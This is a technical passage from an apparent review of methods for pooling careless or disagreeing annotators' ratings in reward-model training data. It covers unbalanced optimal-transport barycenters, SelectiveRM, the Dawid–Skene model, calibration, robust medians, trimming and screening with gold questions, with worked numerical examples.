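The first choice is the scale of the costs, because τ and η only have meaning relative to it. Le and colleagues set τ = 1 in one simulation with costs between 1 and 50 and in another with costs between 0.01 and 0.1. The factor e^(−c/τ) can fall almost to zero in the first but never below 0.9 in the second, so the same τ allows heavy discounting only in the first. For a rating scale, a simple convention is to set the cost of a step between neighbouring answers to 1 and publish the cost table with τ.

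For squared costs on a five-point scale, values of τ between 1 and 4 are reasonable starting points. With these values, the two-sided pull of a single rating is strongest at a distance of one to two points. When an annotator rates an item repeatedly, semi-unbalanced pooling with a single-answer consensus multiplies the relative mass of an answer one point from the consensus by 0.37 at τ = 1 and by 0.78 at τ = 4. For an answer three points away, the factors are 0.0001 and 0.11.

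Theory offers little further guidance. *Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance and barycenter for finitely supported measures* (Heinemann, Klatt and Munk, 2021) studies a related barycenter that can create or destroy mass at a cost, and examines how that cost affects the barycenter's structure. *Unbalanced Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance, plan, and barycenter on finite spaces* (Hundrieser, Heinemann and colleagues, 2022) bounds the error in estimating this barycenter from samples and also analyses the effect of the cost. Neither paper is about annotators, and which distances are suspicious depends on the annotators' habits.

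### How η blurs a five-point scale

If each annotator gives one rating, the smoothed semi-unbalanced consensus puts mass on answer y in proportion to e^(−C(y)/η), where C(y) is the weighted average cost of choosing y. This formula doesn't contain τ, as expected for single ratings. The smoothing spreads even a unanimous verdict to neighbouring answers. If every annotator answers 5 and η = 1, the consensus has 72% of its mass on 5, 27% on 4 and 1% on 3.

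The table gives the consensus mean for this case and for the earlier three-answer example with one slip, which has τ = 1.

| η | Everyone answers 5 | Three answers, one slip |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 5.00 | 2.97 |
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 2.94 |
| 0.2 | 4.99 | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 4.88 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 4.71 | 2.54 |

Blurring pulls ratings at the ends of the scale inwards, because the mass there can spread in only one direction. This shrinks the difference between very good and good responses, which is often what a developer wants the reward model to learn.

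Very small values of η cause numerical errors. *Scenario Tree Reduction via Wasserstein Barycenters* (2024) warns of overflow in ordinary IBP when the smoothing is too weak. With squared costs on a five-point scale, the kernel entry for moving mass from 1 to 5 is e^(−16/η), which standard double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero once η is below about 0.02. Working with logarithms throughout avoids this. An η between 0.05 and 0.1 is a sensible compromise, but an exact solver is better for a scale this short.

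### Annotator weights and κ

Equal weights w_k are a reasonable default. They give an annotator who rates an item ten times the same weight as one who rates it once, though the developer can choose otherwise.

A developer who lowers the weights of annotators with poor records on other items should adjust for how short some records are. One way is to add ten imaginary answers to each record at the group's average accuracy. If that average is 90%, an annotator who got one of two test questions right has an adjusted accuracy of 83%, and one who got 50 of 100 right has 54%. Two-sided pooling also discounts distant answers, so the developer should set the weights before making the final choice of τ.

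Partial transport requires choosing κ instead of τ. *On Robust Wasserstein Barycenter* removes a share 1 − κ of each input by adding a dummy answer that absorbs this mass at zero transport cost. In the three-answer example, κ = 0.8 removes the slip and puts the whole consensus on 3. With κ = 0.9, half of the slip remains, and the mean is 2.89. The right value of 1 − κ is the share of bad answers among an annotator's repeated ratings of an item, or among all the ratings if the developer pools them first.

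### Choosing τ on data

The best way to choose τ is to try several values on labels whose quality the developer knows. Three sources of such labels would complement one another:

- **Gold questions** are items for which experts have agreed on an answer. The developer pools the annotators' ratings at each τ and measures the distance from the experts' answer. For contested items, the experts should supply a distribution.
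- **Repeated items** reveal how often annotators contradict themselves and whether the consensus of one group of annotators predicts that of another. Consistency alone is not enough, because straightliners never contradict themselves.
- **Planted careless annotators** are simulated ones. The developer adds random clicks, straightlining or a shared default answer to real labels at a known rate and measures how far the consensus moves.

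The test items must resemble the real ones. Gold questions tend to be clear-cut, so careful annotators agree on them and strong discounting works well. The table shows the results of two-sided pooling with a single-answer consensus on two items. The first is a clear item with a planted rating of 1, and the second is a contested item with only careful ratings. The target is the mean of the careful ratings.

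| τ | 4, 4, 4, 5 and a planted 1 (target 4.25) | 2, 4, 5, 5 (target 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.19 | 4.68 |
| 4 | 3.97 | 4.23 |
| 16 | 3.70 | 4.05 |
| Ordinary mean | 3.60 | 4.00 |

If 80% of the test items are like the first, τ = 1 has the smallest average error, 0.18, and the ordinary mean has the largest, 0.52. If only 20% are, the ordinary mean is best, with an error of 0.13, and τ = 1 is worst, with 0.56. A developer who tunes τ on easy gold questions could therefore choose the worst setting for difficult items. The comparison should always include the ordinary mean, and the developer should measure the final error on gold questions not used to choose τ.

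Even a careful choice of τ will leave several plausible values, so developers should report results over a range, especially which pairs of responses change order. In the earlier example of a straightliner who rated response X but not response Y, Y ranks first at τ = 1, but X ranks first at τ = 4, by 2.30 to 2.24. A developer could collect more labels for such a pair or leave it out of the reward model's training data.

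## What tests of relaxed transport have shown

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether relaxed transport helps with careless annotators. A developer who tunes τ on planted careless labels would find out. Researchers have tried relaxed transport on clusters of points, on images, and on preference labels that they flipped at random. It usually limited the damage from bad data, but most of that data was easier to recognise than a careless rating between 1 and 5.

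### Outliers among clusters of points

Gazdieva and colleagues tested their semi-unbalanced barycenter on three distributions of points in a plane. Each had four tight clusters about five units from the centre, and matching clusters in different distributions lay one or two units apart. In two of the distributions, 5% of the points were outliers about ten units from the centre.

At τ = 1, the consensus looked much like the ordinary barycenter of the data without outliers. As τ rose to 20 and then to 200, the outliers gained influence. The results are plots without error scores, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size.

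A rough calculation explains the pattern. If the transport cost is half the squared distance, a regular point one unit from its consensus cluster has a cost of 0.5, and an outlier five units away has a cost of 12.5. The outlier's weight relative to the regular point is e^(−12/τ), which is 0.000006 at τ = 1, 0.55 at τ = 20 and 0.94 at τ = 200.

### Two groups with opposite majorities

Another experiment used two distributions, each with an upper and a lower cluster. The upper cluster held 25% of the points in one distribution and 75% in the other. Ordinary transport has to match half of all the mass from a lower cluster to an upper one, and the barycenter puts this mass in the middle, where neither distribution has any. The relaxed barycenter had only an upper and a lower cluster at τ = 1, but closely resembled the ordinary one at τ = 200.

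Gazdieva and colleagues show these results as plots too, but treating each cluster as a single point makes the size of the middle cluster easy to calculate.

| τ | Share of the consensus in the middle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 20 | 15% |
| 200 | 47% |
| Ordinary barycenter | 50% |

An equivalent example for feedback has two groups of annotators who split 25–75 and 75–25 between the ratings 1 and 5. The ordinary barycenter puts half its mass on 3, which nobody chose. With a small τ, the semi-unbalanced barycenter puts half on 1 and half on 5. Linear pooling is simpler and gives exactly the same result, so relaxation improves on the ordinary barycenter here but not on linear pooling.

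### Outliers among images

A third test planted outliers in two sets of inputs. In the set of handwritten digits, 49% were 2s, 50% were 3s and 1% were 7s. In the set of colours, 49.5% were red, 49.5% were green and 1% were white. The consensus was a distribution of coloured digits, and τ was 10. The table gives the acceptance rates when the method drew samples from this distribution.

| Input | Regular inputs accepted | Outliers accepted |
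|---|---|---|
| Digits | 63% | 19% |
| Colours | 71.25% | 5.5% |

Only the ratios between weights within each row matter, because the method scales acceptance rates to the largest weight. The 7s had about 30% of the weight of a regular digit, and white had about 8% of that of a regular colour. Among the accepted inputs, the share of 7s therefore falls from 1% to 0.3%, and the share of white falls from 1% to 0.08%. The test can't show whether the final images are cleaner, because the image generator had learned only 2s and 3s and was unlikely to draw a 7 anyway.

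Gazdieva and colleagues also made young people in photographs look older by moving the images towards a distribution of older faces. The two sets of faces had different proportions of women and men. According to an automatic classifier, the aged faces kept their original gender 88.0% of the time with their method, 63.4% with an ordinary neural barycenter and 69.8% with a simple shift towards older faces.

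These percentages have different denominators, however. The relaxed method rejected 280 of the 872 test images and succeeded on 521 of the remaining 592. The ordinary barycenter, which can't reject images, succeeded on 553 of all 872. Without its score on the 592 accepted images, we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from better transport and how much from skipping difficult cases. About 80% of the rejected images showed women. The method dropped them because the other set contained fewer women, not because anything was wrong with the images.

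### Accuracy on clean data

Some experiments tested whether the solver finds the right barycenter, not whether that barycenter resists outliers. No solvers existed for continuous semi-unbalanced barycenters, so Gazdieva and colleagues built two baselines from methods that transport one distribution to another. Each baseline computes an unbalanced map and stops halfway. The researchers treated a discrete solver's result on 2,000 points as the correct answer.

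| Test and error measure | Unbalanced neural map | Mini-batch method | Gazdieva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral to clusters: map | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Spiral to clusters: barycenter | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Moons to spiral: map | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Moons to spiral: barycenter | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The semi-unbalanced solver was best on three of the four scores. On bell curves with a known semi-unbalanced barycenter, its error was between 0.15% and 0.31% for all values of τ from 0.01 to 10,000. An ordinary solver's error fell from 1.71% at the smallest τ to 0.19% at the largest, which is expected because it is designed to compute a different barycenter.

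The researchers also compared their solver's transport maps with those of the ordinary barycenter. In two dimensions, the maps differed by 3.1% of the barycenter's variance at τ = 1 and by 0.02% at τ = 100. The inputs contained no outliers, so relaxation changes the result even when there are no outliers to discount.

### What the theorems guarantee

Gazdieva and colleagues prove that a semi-unbalanced barycenter exists and that the objective is convex. They don't prove strict convexity, so there may be several equally good barycenters. Their bound on the error of the learned plans compares the destinations that the trained network gives each input point with the correct ones. The average squared Wasserstein distance between them is at most

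2(δ₁ + δ₂) / (ωβ).

Here δ₁ and δ₂ measure how far from the optimum training stopped, β measures how strongly convex the cost minus the potential is, and ω is a lower limit on the weight of any input point. With a KL penalty, ω = e^(−b/τ), where b is the largest possible value of the cost minus the potential. If b is 10, dividing by ω multiplies the bound by about 1.6 at τ = 20 and by about 22,000 at τ = 1. The guarantee is therefore weakest when τ is small, which is also when outliers are discounted most. The researchers also found that, in practice, training could diverge with badly chosen settings and quality could depend on the random seed.

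None of these theorems limits how far outliers can shift the consensus, but a short argument limits how much they can add to the objective. Suppose a share a of an annotator's distribution consists of outliers. The transport plan for the clean distribution can still be used, leaving the outliers unmatched, and the KL penalty then rises by at most −τ log(1 − a). For any consensus, outliers can add at most about 0.05τ to the objective if they make up 5% of the annotator's mass, and about 0.69τ if they make up half, however far away they are. The bound becomes infinite when they make up all of it, as they do for an annotator whose only rating is careless.

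### One contaminated bell curve

The 2024 preprint of *On Barycenter Computation* reports a small experiment on contaminated inputs. It uses two bell curves in a plane and mixes a third, outlying one into the left-hand curve. The ordinary barycenter was a Wasserstein distance of 0.2673 from the barycenter of the clean curves, while the semi-unbalanced one was 0.06 away, or 78% closer.

This is a single example with two inputs, one of them contaminated. The mixture is no longer Gaussian, so the paper's formulas for Gaussian inputs don't strictly cover it. The paper's other experiments compare how fast the algorithms converge on clean data. The preprint lists its small synthetic datasets and lack of practical applications as limitations.

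### How SelectiveRM filters preference labels

The tests closest to human feedback involve SelectiveRM, Pan and colleagues' method for training a reward model on noisy labels. The method leaves out training examples whose labels fit badly with the reward model's predictions for similar texts. Each example has one label, so the method does not pool annotators.

A pretrained language model first turns each prompt and response into a vector z_i. These vectors stay fixed. For each batch, the reward model predicts a score r̂_j for every example, and the cost of matching label r_i to prediction r̂_j is

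C_ij = ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j),

where ℓ is the loss for predicting r̂_j when the label is r_i. A match is cheap only if the texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. Partial transport then matches a fraction κ of the mass as cheaply as possible. The reward model takes a training step on the matched pairs, makes new predictions, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a batch contains four responses with nearly identical text and one unrelated response. The four similar responses are labeled 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the model predicts 0.8 for each. The unrelated response is labeled 0, and the model predicts 0.1. Let ℓ be the absolute difference, and let the text distance be 0 among the similar responses and 1 between them and the unrelated one. With κ = 0.8, the plan keeps four of the five labels. The transport cost is 0.2 for each 1 and 0.1 for the unrelated 0, but it would be at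 least 0.8 for the 0 among the similar responses, so the plan drops that label. Without the text distance, the two 0s would be interchangeable, and the plan could match the 0 among the similar responses to the unrelated response's prediction of 0.1.

### The risk bounds and their assumptions

Pan and colleagues first show why ordinary training struggles. If a label is wrong with probability ρ(x), the expected loss on example x is (1 − ρ(x)) times the loss against the true label plus ρ(x) times the loss against wrong ones. Training reduces both, so the model also learns the errors. For full transport, they then prove that

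loss on true labels ≤ transport cost + Δ × average error rate,

where Δ is the largest possible loss. If a fifth of the labels are wrong and losses lie between 0 and 1, the last term alone is 0.2.

For partial transport, the same bound holds on the selected examples, with the error rate among those examples in place of the overall rate. Pan and colleagues argue that this rate is much lower because wrong labels tend to have high transport costs, but they don't prove it. The bound also shrinks as κ falls simply because it covers fewer examples, so a smaller bound is not in itself evidence of a better reward model.

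The proofs assume that the loss is bounded and symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, and that similar texts have similar true and predicted scores. They also require predictions to change no faster than the text distance, unless the developer rescales that distance in the cost. Absolute error on a fixed scale meets the conditions on the loss. The experiments used binary cross-entropy, which is unbounded and asymmetric, so the theorems don't apply to the version Pan and colleagues tested.

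### Results with flipped labels

The main experiments used three public datasets: HelpSteer, with helpfulness ratings from people; UltraFeedback, with quality scores from GPT-4; and PKU-SafeRLHF, with ratings of how harmful a response is. Pan and colleagues reduced each rating to high or low, then flipped 20% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged. They compared SelectiveRM with ordinary training and 15 other denoising methods. The table gives the mean squared error on the test labels for SelectiveRM, two reduced versions of it, and two of the methods it was compared with. ILDE, one of the strongest alternatives, estimates a distribution of plausible labels for each example.

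| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Full transport, text and label cost | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
| Partial transport, label cost only | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| ILDE | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM had the best result on eight of nine scores (three measures on each of three datasets). The exception was mean absolute error on HelpSteer, where ILDE scored 0.077 and SelectiveRM 0.087. SelectiveRM improved substantially on ordinary training, but it led ILDE by only 0.001 on UltraFeedback, and the published scores have no error bars. Leaving mass unmatched accounted for most of the improvement on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, while on HelpSteer either of the method's two components alone achieved most of it.

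SelectiveRM also reduced the squared error on PKU-SafeRLHF by 24% to 30%, compared with ordinary training, across six underlying language models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues then used the reward models to fine-tune two chatbots, and another language model judged whether the chatbots' answers to harmful requests were safe. The chatbots trained with SelectiveRM had the highest safety scores on all three benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 0.745, 0.268 and 0.684, compared with 0.727, 0.217 and 0.658 for ordinary training.

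Performance was best when κ was close to the share of correct labels, which was 80% in the main experiments, and fell as κ approached 1. Pan and colleagues estimate this share for real labels with Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels.

Results also improved as the batch size grew from 64 to about 512 examples. One likely reason is that the share of wrong labels varies less by chance in larger batches, so a fixed κ fits them better. With 20% of labels flipped, a batch of 64 contains about 13 wrong labels, give or take 3, while a batch of 512 contains about 102, give or take 9.

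### How flipped labels compare with careless ones

If every label has two options, a random clicker is wrong half the time, so flipping 20% of the labels is like having random clickers supply 40% of them, which is a demanding test. Pan and colleagues also tried unequal flip rates, such as 10% for high labels and 20% for low ones. This partly imitates straightlining, since someone who always answers "high" gets only the low items wrong. The squared error on HelpSteer stayed between 0.060 and 0.062 in these tests.

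These flips aren't tied to particular annotators, however. SelectiveRM doesn't use annotators' identities, so it can't detect that hundreds of doubtful labels came from one person. It also relies on wrong labels differing from those of similar texts. If many annotators misread the same guideline, their labels agree, and the reward model may learn the mistake and then drop the correct labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when errors resemble the regular patterns of correct labels.

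### Why careless ratings are harder to spot

A handwritten 7 is always an outlier in a set of 2s and 3s, but a rating is rarely so clear. Suppose that careful annotators rate a response 4 with probability 0.60, 5 with 0.18, 3 with 0.17, 2 with 0.03 and 1 with 0.02, and that a tenth of all ratings are random clicks. These invented figures give the following chances that a rating is careless:

| Rating | Chance that it is a random click |
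|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 5 | 11% |

In the cluster experiment, the outliers were about 50 standard deviations from the nearest regular cluster. Careless ratings on a five-point scale are much closer to sincere ones. The ratings 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5, for example, have a standard deviation of 0.89, so the most distant answer available, a 1, is only 3.4 standard deviations from their mean. Even a 1 is almost as likely to be sincere as careless, and three in five random clicks fall on 3, 4 or 5, where distance gives little reason to discount them.

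The published barycenter tests also add a few outliers to otherwise sound inputs, so they do not support using semi-unbalanced pooling when each annotator rates an item only once. The tests with added outliers relaxed only the inputs, so they provide no evidence about two-sided pooling either.

### The missing experiment

A direct test needs a dataset that records who gave each rating and has at least 15 ratings for every item. The tester would hold back ten ratings per item from vetted annotators as the reference, then pool three, five or more of the others. The dataset must include the ratings that its builders would normally discard, because a rule such as keeping the three closest ratings removes the disagreements the test is about. Some annotators should also rate the same items several times, with long gaps in between, to give semi-unbalanced pooling a fair chance.

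The researchers would then simulate carelessness by replacing some annotators' ratings. For two-sided pooling with one rating per annotator and a single-answer consensus, the predicted result depends on the type of fault.

| Planted fault | How to plant it | Predicted effect of two-sided pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | Replace a tenth of an annotator's ratings with random ones | Helps when the slip is large |
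| Random clicks | Replace all of an annotator's ratings with random ones | Helps, least when clicks land near the consensus |
| Straightlining | Repeat 1, 3 or 5, in separate runs | Helps when the repeated answer is far from the correct one |
| Reversed scale | Replace each rating x with 6 − x | Helps near the ends of the scale, changes nothing at 3 |
| Shared mistake | Give several annotators the same wrong rating on some items | Harms when they outnumber the careful annotators |

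The share of careless annotators should range from 0% to about 40%. The runs at 0% are essential because they show how much discounting reduces accuracy when everyone is careful. Simulated faults may be cleaner than real ones, so the researchers should also include ratings from people who failed attention checks.

The comparison should cover the mean, the median, majority vote, linear pooling, and the ordinary, semi-unbalanced and two-sided barycenters. The researchers would choose τ on separate items. Two measures are needed:

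- **Consensus error** is the distance between the consensus and the reference ratings. For methods that return a distribution, this should be a transport distance as well as the difference in means.
- **Minority loss** is the share of a sincere minority's mass that the consensus removes. It applies to items where, for example, at least a fifth of the reference ratings are two or more points from the most common answer.

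If 30% of careful annotators hold a view too far from the majority's for transport to match the two, a spread-out two-sided consensus gives that view 15.5% of the mass, a minority loss of 48%. On the same ratings, linear pooling has a minority loss of zero, and a single-answer consensus at the majority's rating has a loss of 100%. A method could therefore have a low average consensus error and still erase most minority views.

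The reference ratings are uncertain too. If their standard deviation is 0.9, the mean of ten ratings has a standard error of about 0.28. As long as the reference annotators err independently of the others and have no shared bias, this adds the same amount to every method's expected squared error in the mean, so the comparison stays fair. The number of items matters more. If the difference between two methods' squared errors varies across items with a standard deviation of 0.5, detecting an average difference of 0.05 takes about 800 items at 5% significance and 80% power.

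A developer would benefit most from knowing how much carelessness it takes for discounting to do better than the ordinary mean. For the two items used earlier to compare values of τ, two-sided pooling with τ = 1 does better on average only if more than 54% of the items are like the clear one with a planted 1.

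## Other ways to limit careless annotators

The ordinary mean is the simplest alternative to an unbalanced barycenter, but not the strongest. Statisticians have modelled careless annotators since the 1970s, and several robust barycenters don't use KL penalties. A developer can also identify some careless annotators before pooling any feedback.

### The Dawid–Skene model

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's confusion matrix, or table of error rates, together with the correct labels. The entry A_m(j, k) is the probability that annotator m answers j when the correct label is k. If d(k) is the share of items whose correct label is k, the probability of label k for an item is proportional to

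d(k) × A₁(j₁, k) × … × A_M(j_M, k),

where j₁, …, j_M are the answers it received. The developer knows neither the tables nor the labels, so the usual algorithm (expectation–maximisation, or EM) alternates between them:

1. Guess the labels by majority vote.
2. Fill in each annotator's table by counting their answers to the items with each label.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
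4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each item in proportion to its label probabilities, until the results stop changing.

In this invented example, three careful annotators each slip once, one annotator reverses every label, and one always answers A.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Careful 1 | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | A |
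| Careful 2 | B | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |
| Careful 3 | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B |
| Reverser | B | B | B | B | A | A | A | A |
| Always A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Majority vote | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | A |

Majority vote gets items 5 and 8 wrong. The calculation adds one imaginary A and one imaginary B to each annotator's count for each label so that no probability is zero.

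| Annotator | Says A when label is A: first estimate | Says A when label is B: first estimate | Says A when label is A: final | Says A when label is B: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful 1 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Careful 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Reverser | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Always A | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The first tables give item 5 a 46% probability of being a B. The second round raises this to 70%, and it settles at 94%. Item 8 has the same probabilities, so the model corrects both mistakes.

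In the final tables, an A from the reverser multiplies the odds of A by 0.19/0.81, or about 0.23, so it counts as evidence for B. An A from the annotator who always says A multiplies the odds by 1, so it has no effect. No barycenter of single answers can discount or reverse an annotator's answers this way, because it doesn't use their answers to other items. On item 5, two-sided pooling with a small τ would turn the 3–2 vote for A into a probability of 0.69, reinforcing the mistake.

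The recovery depends on the starting guess, because swapping the names of the two labels, along with the matching table entries, fits the data equally well. If most annotators reversed the scale, the algorithm would converge to the reversed labels and classify the careful minority as the ones who reversed it.

### What the error tables assume

Dawid and Skene assume that every item has one correct label. Ibrahim and colleagues note that this is often untrue in medical diagnosis, sentiment and artistic judgement. Ratings of chatbot answers have much in common with all three.

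The model also needs enough ratings to estimate the tables. With two possible answers, each annotator's table has two free numbers, but on a five-point scale it has 20. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that the number of ratings must grow at least in proportion to the number of annotators times the square of the number of possible answers. Someone who rates 40 responses, spread evenly over the scale, supplies eight ratings for each correct label, from which the model must estimate four probabilities. The model has no built-in order for the answers, so it has to learn from the data that people confuse 4 and 5 more often than 1 and 5.

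Finally, the model assumes that annotators err independently given the correct label. Suppose labels A and B are equally common, and three annotators who are each right 80% of the time all answer A. The model multiplies the odds of A by 4 three times, which gives A a probability of 64/65, or about 98%. If the three always agree because they follow the same ambiguous guideline, the correct probability is only 80%.

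### Calibration of the pooled labels

A method is well calibrated if the labels it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) measured this on 39 datasets with human annotators. Besides majority vote and Dawid–Skene, they tested GLAD, which also models how hard each item is, and CrowdFM, a neural network trained on synthetic crowds. For majority vote, they used a label's share of the votes as its probability. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

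| Method | Unadjusted | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Dawid–Skene | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| GLAD | 13.7 | 6.1 |
| CrowdFM | 12.5 | 4.3 |

Without adjustment, majority vote is underconfident and the other three methods are overconfident by a similar amount. Vote shares are underconfident because they don't move closer to certainty as more annotators vote. If 101 independent annotators are each right 70% of the time, about 70% vote for the correct answer, yet the majority is almost certain to be right. Singer and colleagues prove that, as the crowd grows, vote shares can become calibrated only if the average annotator is almost always right. The Bayesian rule is perfectly calibrated when its model of the annotators is true, so Dawid–Skene's overconfidence suggests that real annotators violate its assumptions. Shared mistakes would produce this overconfidence,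 but the study did not isolate the cause.

Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, with T chosen on items with known labels. In the example with three annotators who always agree, T = 3 turns odds of 64 into odds of 4 and restores the correct 80%. Two-sided pooling of single votes with a very small τ squares the vote shares, which is the same as temperature scaling with T = ½. This moves underconfident vote shares in the right direction. But even a T fitted to the data reduced majority vote's gap by only 1.4 points, so I don't expect two-sided pooling to fix calibration by itself.

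### Medians and clipped costs

Statisticians measure a pooling method's robustness by its breakdown point, the smallest share of inputs that someone must corrupt to move the result arbitrarily far. *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa, 2026) proves that one corrupted input is enough for the ordinary Wasserstein barycenter, and that entropic smoothing doesn't help. On a scale from 1 to 5, however, the possible shift is limited, and one annotator in five can move the mean by at most 0.8 points.

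The Wasserstein median, another name for the absolute-cost barycenter, has a breakdown point of about one half. Carlier, Chenchene and Eichinger (2023), in *Wasserstein medians*, also show that if annotators with more than half the weight give the same distribution, the median is exactly that distribution. With an even number of annotators, the median may not be unique. If one annotator answers 3 and another 5, every distribution between 3 and 5 is a median. Averaging the two cumulative distributions puts half the mass on each rating, while averaging the quantile functions puts all of it on 4, so a developer who buys two or four labels per item must choose a convention.

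The Huber cost, which is quadratic up to a distance c and linear beyond it, gives a compromise between the mean and the median. A rating's pull grows with its distance up to c and then stays constant. Cardoso-Perelló and González-Sanz (2026), in *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data*, prove that the resulting barycenter has a breakdown point of essentially one half. The objective is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a poor solution near a stray rating, as it can with two-sided pooling and a single-answer consensus.

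The Huber cost applies to each movement of mass, not to the annotator's total distance from the consensus. Suppose the consensus is 4 and an annotator gives nine ratings of 4 and one of 1. The W₂ distance is 0.95, so clipping the total distance at c = 1 would leave the annotator's pull of 0.3 unchanged. Clipping the three-point movement between 1 and 4 reduces the pull to 0.1.

Bonnet-Weill and colleagues limit influence more strictly by adding a pull towards a fixed anchor x₀. For single ratings x_k with weights w_k, their regularized median minimises

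(y − x₀)²/L + w₁|y − x₁| + … + w_K|y − x_K|.

Annotators with a combined weight of w can then move the result by at most Lw, even if they are in the majority. With an anchor of 3, L = 1 and equal weights, the ratings 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1 give 3.3, and changing the 1 to a 5 gives 3.5. But five ratings of 5 also give only 3.5. For them to give 5, L must be at least 4, and one annotator in five can then move the result by up to 0.8 points, which is no better than the mean. The guarantee is more useful on open-ended scales. Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare videos, uses related methods for its recommendations.

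### Trimming and truncation

*Wide Consensus for Parallelized Inference* (2015) defines a trimmed barycenter, which removes a set share of the total weight from the inputs that fit the consensus worst. Unlike partial transport with the same κ for everyone, it can drop an annotator entirely. *Robust clustering tools based on optimal transportation* (2016) extends this to several centres. With two centres and 20% trimming, the ratings 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 give centres at 1 and 5, which keeps both camps but discards the annotator who gave a 3.

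The next table compares these rules on the two items used earlier to choose τ. The 1 in the first item is planted, while all ratings in the second are careful.

| Method | 4, 4, 4, 5, 1 (target 4.25) | 2, 4, 5, 5 (target 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 3.60 | 4.00 |
| Median | 4.00 | 4 to 5 |
| Huber cost, c = 1 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| Trimming 20% of the weight | 4.25 | 4.50 |
| Truncated cost, two-point cap | 4.25 | 4.67 |
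| Two-sided unbalanced, τ = 1 | 4.19 | 4.68 |

The methods that remove the planted 1 most completely also overshoot most on the contested item. The Huber cost removes less of the planted 1 and overshoots less. Two items are too few to rank the methods, but they show that unbalanced transport has no special ability to distinguish carelessness from disagreement.

The truncated cost in the table comes from Cheng and Liu's robust barycenter. They tested it on 100 bell curves, replacing up to a quarter of them with curves centred far from the rest. The average distance from the correct barycenter was 6.6 with a cap of 30 and 10.5 with a cap of 70, which almost never applied because the largest possible distance was about 72. The truncated barycenter also did better than a Wasserstein median based on W₂. Cheng and Liu chose the cap by comparing the results with the correct barycenter, which a developer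 wouldn't have.

When extreme values were added to stock returns, the barycenter that uses truncation moved only 0.06 from the barycenter of the clean data, while the ordinary barycenter and the median each moved 0.87. This test favours truncation, because the clean data were what remained after an outlier detector removed extreme returns.

*On Robust Wasserstein Barycenter* presents a method that discards a fixed share of each input. Its results depend strongly on where the noise is. The researchers added noise to 3,000 handwritten digits on a 28 by 28 pixel grid and measured how far the barycenter moved. When the noise made up 10% of the mass and lay mostly outside the grid, with a mean and standard deviation of 60, the distance was 0.85 for their method and 474 for the ordinary barycenter. When the mean and standard deviation were 20, so that much of the noise overlapped the digits, the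 distances were 0.56 and 0.57. Careless ratings on a short scale resemble the overlapping noise much more closely.

In the same paper, the KL-relaxed method of Le and colleagues failed to produce a result in almost all of these tests because it was numerically unstable. An exact solver avoids this problem on a five-point scale.

### Gold questions and repeated items

Screening removes unreliable annotators before their labels are pooled. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that supervision, expert selection and incentives become expensive for very large datasets, but a few test questions per person are affordable.

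Suppose a developer gives each annotator 20 comparisons with known answers and requires 16 correct. Someone who clicks at random passes 0.6% of the time, and a careful annotator with 90% accuracy fails 4.3% of the time. With five comparisons and a pass mark of four, the random clicker passes 19% of the time and the careful annotator fails 8% of the time. The correct answer should be on the left half the time. If it were on the left in 80% of the 20 comparisons, someone who always clicked left would get 16 correct and pass.

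Gold questions can also expose a mistake that most annotators share, which a median or an error model initialized from majority vote cannot do. This works only if the questions cover the misunderstood guideline and the experts understood it correctly.

Repeating items to check whether annotators give the same answer requires no experts, but it catches fewer faults. It can expose annotators who click at random, since on a five-point scale they repeat their earlier answer only 20% of the time. It misses annotators who consistently reverse the scale or give every item the same rating.

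### Response times

A very fast answer can come from carelessness or from an easy choice, so rejecting fast answers can also remove careful ones. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, b or −b. The average speed of accumulation, v, is the difference in value between the options. The probability of choosing the better option is σ(2bv), the Bradley–Terry formula. Stronger preferences lead to faster choices. With b = 1.25, the average decision takes 1.51 time units when v = 0.25 and 0.62 when v = 2.

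Their method gives each choice a weight that depends on its response time and recovers the average preference of a varied group, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. They tested it on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. With 5,000 of these choices, the estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the group's average preference, compared with about 0.994 without response times.

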